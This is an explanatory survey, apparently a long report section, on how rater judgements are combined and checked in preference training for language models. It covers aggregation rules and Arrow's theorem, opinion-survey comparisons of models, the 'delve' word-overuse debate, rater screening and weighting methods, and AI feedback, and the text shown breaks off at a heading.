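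Protecting the worst-off group means choosing the response that leaves the least satisfied group as well off as possible. This assumes the developer can compare gains and losses between groups. A tiny group can block an answer that helps everyone else, even if its own loss is small. Kim and colleagues note that such methods generally need to know which group each rater belongs to, which developers often don't know.

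Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need group labels. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that people judge the response by different standards. They tested it on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best version of the new method ranked responses by the low end of their range, which cut this to 13%. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

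The range shows that a response is contested, but not who objects or why, and careless labels could also widen it. Ranking responses by the low end of the range gives objectors something close to a veto. This helps when they object to instructions for causing harm, but it could also suppress an answer that a minority needs.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires developers to choose explicitly whose judgements count. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer decides which kinds of rater sit on a simulated jury, and the software combines their predicted verdicts. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, a proportional jury of 12 would have seven supporters of A and five of B, but giving the minority seven seats would reverse the verdict. The method needs many labels from each identified rater and depends on accurate predictions.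 Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that demographic traits alone would not be enough for accurate predictions.

### Models adapted to users

A developer that can give different users different answers doesn't have to pick one side when judgements conflict. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a training method for users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as women, students and Spanish speakers. The method learns from one comparison per person and is meant to serve every group nearly as well as the best single mixture of responses for that group would.

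The researchers tested the new method on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate comparisons. With this method, the worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction its best fixed mixture could provide (an average distortion of 1.08), up from 78% with Nash learning (1.28). In a second test, they used six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings.

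The method requires knowing which groups users belong to, both during training and when the model answers them, which raises privacy concerns. Small groups need more data, and groups whose members want different things gain little. The benefit may also be smaller for chatbots than for coffee, since participants in PRISM-X liked a personalised model only slightly more than a shared one.

Adaptation also assumes that an answer mainly affects the person who asked for it. If a user wants help humiliating a colleague, the answer also affects the colleague, who has no say in the user's settings.

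### Whether any rule can be neutral

Each of these rules, including the standard one, favours somebody. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can always follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people compare those two, and avoid giving one person the final say. The Borda count fails the second requirement, which is why adding C changed the ranking of A and B. A critic can therefore object that developers present the choice of rule as a technical step when it is a value judgement.

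Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, accept that the choice of rule is a value judgement. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that the Bradley–Terry method suits raters who are trying to estimate the same truth and make random mistakes. For cases where people have legitimately different values, the paper proposes assessing rules against explicit requirements, called axioms. Unanimity requires that A score higher than B if everyone prefers A. Majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent it, the model should produce that ranking.

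Ge and colleagues prove that standard training can violate both requirements when the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores a response by adding up its features with fixed weights. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Disagreement over some comparisons keeps the weights small, so the model can't fit every comparison well. Training then fits comparisons between very different responses at the expense of those between similar ones, and the model may get a similar pair wrong even though everybody agrees about it. They also prove that somewhat more flexible reward models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width, can fail in the same way.

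These are constructed examples, and nobody has shown how often a large reward model contradicts unanimous raters. A model that could give any score to any response would match the raters' preference whenever they were unanimous. Kim and colleagues assume such a model in their analysis, and so conclude that RLHF meets this requirement.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy keep standard training but change the data. If the comparisons cover all kinds of difference between responses evenly and the differences are equally large, a linear model satisfies unanimity, though it can still violate majority consistency. Kim and colleagues add a requirement that each group's favourite response appear at least roughly in proportion to the group's size. Comparisons don't always show how many people have each favourite, so their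 method estimates the possible shares and trains the model to fit them.

The critic can reply that choosing the requirements is also a value judgement. Majority consistency and proportionality conflict in the 60/40 example, and a developer can't use a theorem to decide which matters more. But the requirements give people something specific to argue about. Few would defend a rule that overrules unanimous raters, and a developer who chooses majority rule for questions about abortion can at least state that choice and give reasons.

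## Tracing whose values a trained model reflects

A developer knows which rule it used to combine its raters' judgements. Someone who sees only the finished model's answers can't tell how much that rule, or anything else in training, contributed to them. Suppose that a chatbot always offers a grieving user secular comfort and never mentions faith. At least six sources could explain this:

| Possible source | How it could lead to secular replies |
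|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Most of the writing on grief from which the model learned to predict words was secular |
| Guidelines | The developer told raters to mark down replies that assume a religion |
| Raters' own views | Most raters found secular comfort more helpful |
| Choice of prompts and responses | Raters never saw a religious reply, so they couldn't choose one |
| Aggregation rule | A narrow majority preferred secular replies, and training magnified its lead |
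| AI feedback | A model that judged the replies gave secular ones higher scores |

Different sources can produce exactly the same model. A model that writes the secular reply 95% of the time may have done so before training, with raters who had no preference. Or it may have written both replies equally often until a 57% majority of raters raised the secular share to 95%, with the penalty strength β at 0.1. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from them which one happened.

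### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Researchers have nevertheless learned a good deal by giving models the same questions as people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For each question, their score is

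1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. If half of a group chooses the first of four options and half the second, while a model always chooses the first, half of the group's answers would have to move one step to match the model's. W is then 0.5 and the score is 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

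The study included models from before and after training on human feedback. These are the average scores for two from OpenAI, davinci, which had only pretraining, and text-davinci-003, which also had RLHF:

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
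| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model most closely matched liberal and well-off groups, but davinci matched even those groups better. This is partly because the later model typically gave more than 99% probability to a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden, while people in every group disagree among themselves. AI21's model trained with human feedback still resembled the pretrained models, so such training does not always produce a liberal shift.

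Santurkar and colleagues warn against crediting the shift to OpenAI's raters, even though the InstructGPT contractors were also mostly young and educated, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. Their own results include an example of the risk. The models matched Americans over 65 poorly, and InstructGPT had almost no raters of that age. But the models without any human feedback had the same weakness, and a shortage of older raters can't explain it in those models.

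The findings on religion also fit the explanation badly. Many of the InstructGPT raters were Bangladeshi, and most Bangladeshis are Muslim. Yet OpenAI's models trained with human feedback matched the views of non-religious Americans better than those of American Muslims. This is weak evidence, because American and Bangladeshi Muslims may hold different views and OpenAI's survey of its raters was small.

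Newer models also lean in a common direction. The slant towards secular and self-expression values that Zhang and colleagues found in English was weaker but still present in French, Italian and Portuguese. If each developer's raters had left a distinct mark, the models would probably differ more. But developers often hire through the same vendors, so the common lean could come from similar raters, as well as from similar pretraining text and guidelines.

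### How the question changes the score

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such results depend on the wording of the prompt. The researchers gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 countries, and asked each question alone and with three kinds of added wording. The survey is a solid basis for comparison because it has more than 1,000 respondents in each country, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). The table shows the average gap between a model's answers and people's, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap.

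| Model | Question alone | "I am from [country]" | "Answer as if you are from [country]" | "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

GPT-5.4's gap was about a fifth smaller when the prompt asked for a prediction than when it contained only the question. Only the prompt changed, not the model's training or its raters. The model evidently has information about how people in other countries answer, probably mostly from pretraining text. Later training may affect which values appear by default without removing the others. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the fact that models could write traditional answers on request.

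The predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan and Egypt, whose answers differ sharply from those of English-speaking countries, and they improved more on religion than on any other subject. For Britain, GPT-5.4's predictions were only 0.010 closer to the public's answers than its plain English answers were. All four models did worse on questions about trust in institutions. A single overall score can therefore hide the fact that a model matches the public closely on religion but poorly on government.

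Forcing models to choose an answer also affects their scores. Wedgwood and colleagues told the models to pick one listed option and, if unsure, "choose the closest option that best matches your view". A chatbot that would normally describe both sides of a moral dispute then has to pick a side. The prompt that asked models to predict someone else's answer included the same instruction, so it asked for both that person's view and the model's own. In the study by Santurkar and colleagues, some models trained with human feedback declined to answer as little as 1–2% of the time, although developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues. Multiple-choice tests may therefore reveal leanings that users rarely see in conversation.

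A single answer also can't match a divided public. If people split evenly between two neighbouring options out of four, the gap is at least 0.17 whichever option the model picks. Refusals distort the comparison too, because the researchers could score only the answers they received. Gemini's predictions improved slightly more than GPT-5.4's (0.075 against 0.073), but it gave usable answers to 79% of these questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

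### The case of "delve"

The best-known attempt to trace a model's habits to its raters concerns the word "delve". In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that he had received a business proposal containing the word, which he took as a sign of ChatGPT. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, collected indignant replies, including one that called it "normal regular parlance in Nigeria". Alex Hern then suggested in a Guardian column that companies such as OpenAI outsource rating work to countries like Nigeria, and that raters there may have taught the models their own formal English. Simon Willison summarised the column in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* and called Hern's explanation "a pretty solid theory".

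Nigerian English could also have reached the models without raters. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) reports that many people came to accept that the models picked up the word from Nigerian writing in their web training text.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for evidence of both routes. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in research abstracts that they had ChatGPT-3.5 write. It appeared about three times per million words in a collection of scientific abstracts, and less than once per million in both Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news texts. The word is much rarer in these kinds of text, which probably went into pretraining, than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also searched samples of English from around the world and found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common.

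That search was too small to rule out a Nigerian origin, because most of the samples contain about a million words. If a word occurs twice per million words in one variety and six times in another, it could easily turn up three times in each sample.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. When "delve" was in the first sentence, about 58% preferred the version without these words. For the other words, participants had no clear preference. They may have learned by then to associate "delve" with AI, so their choices are a poor guide to what raters preferred before ChatGPT's release.

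Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), came closer to real rating work. The researchers had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also been trained on instructions and human preferences. The version with the additional training used "underscore" as a verb about 29 times as often and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. Preference training is a plausible cause, but the versions also differed in other ways.

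Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries where English is official or widely used, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the words that the second Llama version favoured. After inattentive participants were dropped, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the abstract with more of these words.

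Even such a small preference could matter. It corresponds to a score difference of about 0.10, and with β = 0.1, ideal training would shift a model from writing both kinds of abstract equally often to writing the wordier kind 72% of the time.

But the preference itself is uncertain. Juzek and Ward's simpler test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. Their second test allows for this and gives the same estimate, 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. They report that result as highly significant because they compare it with zero. Random choices would give 50%, and the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above that, so the difference could be chance.

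The study also provides no direct evidence about "delve" or about Africa. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained "delve" or any of 20 other notorious words, and had no comparison group in Europe or North America, so British or American participants might have chosen the same abstracts. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that age, dialect or the task itself could explain the result, since people who skim an unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality. Commercial raters may skim more. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* notes that the participants earned $15 an hour, whereas technology companies have paid raters less than $2.

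Two other facts count against a simple Nigerian explanation. The InstructGPT raters in OpenAI's survey were mainly Asian and American, though later models may have had different raters. The words that the models overused also changed quickly. In abstracts by GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Nigerian English did not change that much in the time between the two models. OpenAI may have intervened, or raters may have turned against a word that had become a joke.

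On this evidence, training after pretraining probably made these words more common, and raters' choices may have contributed. Nobody has shown that raters in Africa favoured them more than raters elsewhere would have.

### Changing one source at a time

Experiments can trace a model's values better than comparisons of finished models can, because researchers can keep most of the training the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) kept the preference labels fixed and changed the pretrained model from which the reward model was built. A reward model starts with the associations its underlying language model has learned.

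The researchers first examined ten leading public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. An earlier study by Christian and others had found that one Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and one Llama-based reward model to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference labels.

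To test whether this pattern was general, they used a word list that psychologists had compiled for two kinds of concern. "Agency" covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "friends". The Llama group ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma group did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, before any rater's judgement had influenced them.

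Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical labels and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". These shifts were not enough to erase the initial difference between the models. In a second dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen.

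More training data does not necessarily remove differences between reward models. Two that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. Their training included a step designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

In the formula for the ideal trained model, the starting model affects the result through its own odds. These findings show that it can also affect the scores that are supposed to represent the raters. A developer who builds both the chatbot and the reward model on the same pretrained model may therefore count its leanings twice. The effect should be largest on subjects that the labels rarely cover, because the reward model has little other information about them. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers and, in the controlled training, from models with two or three billion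 parameters, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a long reply from a commercial assistant.

Ali and colleagues changed the raters instead, and Zhang and colleagues changed the candidate responses. Both changes affected the trained models. Pretraining, raters and the choice of responses can therefore each affect a model. None of these experiments compared detailed guidelines with loose ones, so they can't show how far a company's rules override its raters' views.

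### An experiment that could settle the matter

To find out how much raters' values contribute to a model, a developer would train several copies that differ only in who rated the responses. All copies would start from the same pretrained model and use the same prompts, candidate responses, aggregation rule and training settings. Raters from two countries would judge the same pairs of responses, and the developer would use several vendors in each country so that one manager's habits are not mistaken for a national difference. The developer would not use AI feedback.

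The developer should also vary the guidelines. In each country, half of the raters, chosen at random, would simply pick the reply they prefer, and the other half would follow the company's full rules. Suppose that 55% of raters in country A and 45% in country B prefer secular comfort when they choose freely, but that 60% in both countries choose it when a rule tells them not to assume a religion. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the ideal trained models would write secular replies this often:

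| Instruction to raters | Raters from country A | Raters from country B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the reply you prefer | 88% | 12% |
| Follow the company's rules | 98% | 98% |

In this invented case, the company's rules would completely remove the large effect that raters' values would otherwise have on the models. If the two models in the bottom row still differed clearly, the company could not say that its raters merely applied its rules.

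Some of the difference between any two models is due to chance. To measure it, the developer can randomly split the raters from one country into halves and train a model on each half's ratings. A difference between countries is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the difference between the halves. The candidate responses must also express different values, or the developer might wrongly conclude that raters' backgrounds are irrelevant. Repeating the experiment with a second pretrained model would show whether changing the raters matters more or less than changing the pretrained model.

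The test of the finished models should use new prompts and ordinary conversation as well as survey questions. People from both countries could judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Counting words such as "delve" would add almost no work and, if one of the countries were Nigeria, would finally test the claim about geography.

For a commercial model, only its developer can run this experiment, usually with help from its vendors. The developer has the pretrained model, the prompts, the responses and the full guidelines, while the vendors may hold the only records of where raters live. Outsiders also lack basic documentation about the raters. Existing labels would probably not be enough, because raters in different countries seldom judge the same pairs of responses.

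Researchers outside the companies can run a partial version. The Community Alignment dataset from Zhang and colleagues at Meta is public, and 44% of its judgements come with a written explanation. Anyone could train a separate copy of an open model on the labels from each of its five countries. If the countries contributed equally, each copy would have about 47,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues needed more than that to remove most of the difference between two pretrained models, so the copies should all start from the same one. Raters in different countries also worked partly in different languages, which would complicate the comparison.

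A separate survey by Meta's researchers gives cleaner evidence on people's choices, since participants in all five countries judged professional translations of the same prompts and responses. But its 60 prompts are too few to train a general assistant.

### Raters' values or the company's rules

González Barman and colleagues argue that the make-up of the group giving feedback may significantly influence a model. Ziems and colleagues likewise write that annotators' judgements carry their social position into what a model learns to value, although managers and clients often set the priorities. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) use the phrase "tyranny of the crowd worker" for a situation in which a few people's preferences pass as universal, whether those people label the data or write the guidelines. The phrase blurs the considerable difference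 between a rater in Manila and a policy team in California.

Raters can change a model, but it remains unproven that their values explain why commercial assistants lean as they do on religion or politics. Survey matches are weak evidence because some of the same gaps appear in pretrained models, before raters are involved. The "delve" case doesn't establish a link to a particular country either.

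The opposing claim, that raters only apply the company's rules, is plausible only where a rule is explicit. A rater may privately disagree with an instruction about slurs but follow it, and the label will still record the rule. Guidelines can't cover every choice, though. Probably no company told its raters to reward the word "nuanced", for example. Where no rule applies, the label has to come from the rater's own judgement or from a shortcut such as trusting formal words.

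Hiring also links the two claims. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly because their labels agreed with those of its researchers. When such a rater freely picks the answer the company would have picked, the label reflects both the rater's view and the company's choice of rater. Developers also choose the pretrained model, the prompts, the responses raters see and the rule for combining their labels. Even if the experiment showed that raters' views matter a great deal, the company would still have decided whose views to collect.

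## Selecting and checking raters, and replacing them with written principles

Developers try to improve raters' judgements at every stage, from hiring to dismissal. Each step removes some errors but can add others.

| Step | Error it catches | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Raters lack the language or knowledge for the task | Whole groups of people are missing |
| Qualification test | Candidates read, write or judge poorly | Those who pass share the staff's views |
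| Training | Raters misunderstand the guidelines | Raters copy the trainer's taste |
| Items with known answers | Raters don't read the material | Raters lose work over one slip or a debatable "right" answer |
| Repeated items | Raters are careless or undecided | Raters stick to an old answer to look consistent |
| Feedback | Raters keep making the same mistake | Raters defer to the reviewer |
| Removal | Some raters cheat or never improve | Honest dissenters leave with them |

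### Hiring and testing

Zhang and colleagues asked the vendor recruiting raters for the Community Alignment dataset to match each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. The final pool differed considerably from the target proportions they supplied. The vendor also required some English, and raters wrote their feedback in English so that managers could audit it. This made poor work easier to spot but excluded people who speak no English. OpenAI set no demographic quotas for InstructGPT, saying it could not legally hire contractors on that basis.

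Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend screening raters for reasoning ability. They gave ten people a reasoning test, then had them judge twice whether GPT-4 had answered similar questions correctly. High scorers repeated 92% of their judgements and low scorers 45%, which is fewer than random guessing would produce. Ten people are too few to justify a hiring rule. The questions also had right answers, so the results are poor evidence about matters of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues, moreover, found that raters' traits hardly predict inconsistency.

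*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of models, describes an unusually detailed process for qualifying raters. Candidates took four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, they graded and ranked responses in 31 questions and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. In the last, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff scored the responses by hand.

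A test like the third can select for opinions even when every candidate is competent. Suppose two equally careful groups apply in equal numbers. Members of the first have a 90% chance of agreeing with the staff on each question, and members of the second have an 80% chance. This gap is about three questions in 31 and could come entirely from different values. Yet 81% of the first group would pass and 23% of the second, so the first group would make up 78% of the new raters. These raters would appear to agree often, partly because the company had rejected people who disagreed with its staff.

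*D2VBench* (2026), a dataset of everyday value dilemmas, filtered annotators even more explicitly. It required a master's degree, "no obvious value biases" and a kappa above 0.75 with reference labels on 50 trial items. A thoughtful person with unusual views on such dilemmas could fail, and the dataset's creators decided which views were unusual.

Whether this is a fault depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to cases its staff have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public.

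Screening raters for agreement with staff suits the first role but undermines the other two, which require raters whose answers can differ from the developer's. Coyne warns that a company may advertise its raters' independence while controlling their answers, which makes the company seem less responsible for the results than it is.

### Training and checks during the work

Training raters can correct misunderstandings before they affect the data. Zhang and colleagues had each rater complete ten practice tasks and told raters to follow their own preferences, not what the company might value. *D2VBench* had annotators repeat practice rounds until their labels matched the expected ones closely enough. Repeating rounds teaches annotators the expected answers as well as the task, so their later agreement is weaker evidence that those answers are right.

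In the Community Alignment project, 9.4% of the practice tasks were attention tests. For example, a prompt might ask for an essay for a school science project, and only one response would be an essay, while the others offered a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Zhang and colleagues removed people who failed two or more of these tests. The tests catch raters who aren't reading, but almost anyone who reads the responses will pass, so they don't show whether a rater can find a subtle error.

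A check with very few items can also exclude good raters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, set a pass mark of 80% and excluded an annotator who passed two of three attention checks. With only three checks, that mark allows no mistakes, so a careful person who slips on 5% of checks would fail about 14% of the time. Another annotator passed the checks but agreed little with the others on one question (average kappa 0.13), so paying attention did not ensure that annotators understood the task in the same way.

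*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes checking raters with preference questions that have highly certain answers. Raters are then less likely to lose work over a matter of opinion. They can still defeat the checks by colluding, for instance by sharing the answers.

Giving raters the same item twice checks their consistency without an answer key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends similar calibration tasks and periodic audits to detect drift. But a rater who expects to lose work for inconsistency has a reason to repeat an old answer even if they now think it was wrong.

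Feedback can likewise pull raters towards the reviewer's opinion. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on whether AI agents reveal sensitive information, reduced this risk by recording raters' own judgements first. Raters submitted their labels, their preference and a written explanation before they saw an AI-generated comparison of the information in the two responses.

### When dissent looks like cheating

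Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks. Many projects instead use statistical filters, which score raters by how well their labels fit everyone else's and drop the lowest scorers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. One dataset contained safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers.

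For the safety ratings, two of the filters classified people slightly more accurately than a rule that removed nobody, and did best when they dropped only the lowest 2% to 4% of people. For the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers moved away from those of the honest participants.

Most spammers' answers looked much like anyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but the filters were mostly better at catching random clicking. If the majority of raters consider 80% of items harmless, someone who always clicks "harmless" agrees with the majority 80% of the time. A careful rater with different views may agree only 75% of the time, so a filter based on agreement would remove the careful rater first.

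Two datasets are a narrow basis for a general limit of 5%. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets, but only these two had both known spammers and enough labels per question.

*PrivacyAlign* instead screens raters by the reasons they give. A language model flags vague explanations, and people review raters with many flags before removing anyone. A rater who disagrees with the others but gives specific reasons can pass this review, but so can a careless rater who pastes in a chatbot's explanation.

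### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer can also keep all the raters but give some of them more influence. Many methods for doing this build on one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. A simple version starts by treating the majority answer to each item as correct and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they gave that answer. It then works out the probable answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

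For a choice between two answers that are equally likely at the outset, the vote of a rater who is right with probability q has the weight

ln(q / (1 − q))

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the more accurate rater chooses A and two of the less accurate raters choose B, the weighted vote picks A by 2.20 to 0.81, whereas a simple majority vote would pick B. A has an 80% chance of being correct.

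*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preference labels. Its method also estimates which comparisons are ties and leaves them out of training. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, it classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally. The remaining comparisons have more influence on training when reliable raters agree on them, though a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters still gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous vote.

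A small Llama model trained this way won 46.6% of comparisons on a benchmark of difficult prompts, up from 43.7% with standard direct preference optimisation. A Qwen model's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. An AI model judges the comparisons, so the results don't show whether people with minority views would prefer models trained this way.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated the labels in the same position on each item's list as if one person had given them. Most results improved there too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dropping close calls rather than from knowing which raters are reliable.

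These methods assume that each comparison has one true answer, so they can mistake a minority view for poor work. Suppose 80 raters share one outlook, 20 share another, and all of them answer carefully. The groups agree on half of the items and give opposite answers to the rest. The program treats the larger group's answers as correct and calculates that members of the smaller group are right 50% of the time. Their weight is then ln(1), or zero, the same as for someone tossing a coin, so their labels have no effect even on the items where everyone agrees.

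*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) avoids this by estimating a separate answer for each group and judging raters against their own group. In a simulation of 150 raters, about a fifth of them in a minority, older methods missed more of the minority's answers as the groups disagreed on more items, while the new method recovered most of them. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method.

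The simulated raters differed only by group and by how often they answered carelessly, as the method assumes. Members of real groups disagree more with each other. In the offensiveness study by Davani and colleagues, individuals differed far more than countries did. If a developer grouped those raters by country, the program would still count most dissent as error.

### Weighting a pool to match the users

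Another kind of weight corrects for a rater pool that doesn't resemble the model's users. Each rater's weight is their group's share of users divided by its share of raters. Suppose a group makes up 10% of 1,000 raters but 40% of users. Its 100 raters each get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the other 900 each get 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

Weighting can change the result. If 70% of the group and 45% of the other raters prefer detailed answers, the unweighted share who prefer them is 47.5% and the weighted share is 55%. In training, the developer can multiply each label's effect by its rater's weight.

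The cost is precision, because a large part of the result now depends on a few people. The number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 100 × 16 + 900 × 0.444, or 2,000. The weighted sample is therefore as precise as one of 1,000²/2,000 = 500 equally weighted raters, and the standard error of a result near 50% rises from about 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

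That calculation assumes that raters judge independently. If the 100 people in the group all work in one team and their labels have a correlation of 0.05, they provide only as much information as about 17 independent raters. Weighting also can't correct for differences between these 100 people and the users they represent. A quota that brings in 400 members of the group avoids the loss of precision, but, as Zhang and colleagues found, a vendor may not be able to fill it.

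### Experts or a representative sample

Representation matters for some questions and expertise for others. This table adapts Coyne's examples:

| Question | Whom to ask |
|---|---|
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | People with medical knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | A representative sample of the community concerned |
| Should the model take a side in a political controversy or decline? | A representative sample of the public, with power to decide |
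| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The company, perhaps after consulting customers |

A dangerous dose is still dangerous if a thousand randomly chosen people approve it. But twenty doctors are poor evidence of what a country finds offensive, because they may differ from the rest of the population in age, income and education, and medical training doesn't help them answer that question.

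Many tasks combine both kinds of question. When a chatbot explains a poor prognosis, doctors can check whether the prognosis is right, while patients can better judge whether the wording is too blunt. Coyne recommends collecting these judgements separately and choosing, instructing and checking raters differently for each. This requires more work, and someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone.

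Another objection is that random selection alone gives nobody the right to decide how a chatbot discusses politics. Coyne partly agrees. A representative group could have this authority, but the company would probably also have to accept its decisions as binding, because a group that the company can ignore is only advising it.

### Criteria written by experts

Experts can also write the standard that other people or models apply. Suppose a lawyer writes these criteria for answers to a question about tenancy law:

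- The answer states the correct rule (5 points).
- It mentions the main exceptions (3 points).
- It uses plain language (2 points).

An answer that meets the first criterion and covers the exceptions gets 8 points, and one that meets the first criterion and uses plain language gets 7. Another lawyer who agrees about the law but gives 2 points for exceptions and 3 for plain language would reverse the order. The list shows this difference in priorities, which an overall preference label would hide. But the list can leave out something an expert would have noticed on reading the answer, and then no response scored with the list is checked for it.

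*Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, assigned its criteria to different panels, and experts scored those that required specialised knowledge. Two criteria were so subjective that they needed additional raters for a stable average. When a trainee's score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor read the trainee's comments to judge how serious the discrepancy was, so trainees could explain their reasons for scoring differently.

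### How AI feedback works

AI feedback takes this delegation further, because a model applies the written standard. In a typical version:

1. People write principles, such as "choose the response that is less likely to help someone commit a crime".
2. A language model writes two responses to each prompt.
3. A judging model reads the prompt, both responses and a principle, and picks the response that fits the principle better.
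4. The developer records this choice as a preference label and trains on many such labels, as it would on human ones.

Anthropic introduced a well-known form of this method in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI, because the principles act as a constitution for the model. Coyne reports that, in early studies, training on AI feedback cost much less than training on human feedback and produced benchmark results that were about as good or better.

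When a single judging model replaces many raters, however, no other raters' labels offset its errors. If it always gives the same verdict on a comparison, asking it 1,000 times provides no more information than asking once. It can also make a narrow preference look unanimous. If 55% of human raters prefer A to B, the fitted difference in score is about 0.20. If a judging model gives A a slightly higher probability but always outputs the more probable option, every label favours A, and the labels no longer show that the choice was close. Developers can reduce this problem by training on the judging model's probabilities instead of its final choices.

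### Asking the public to write or test the principles

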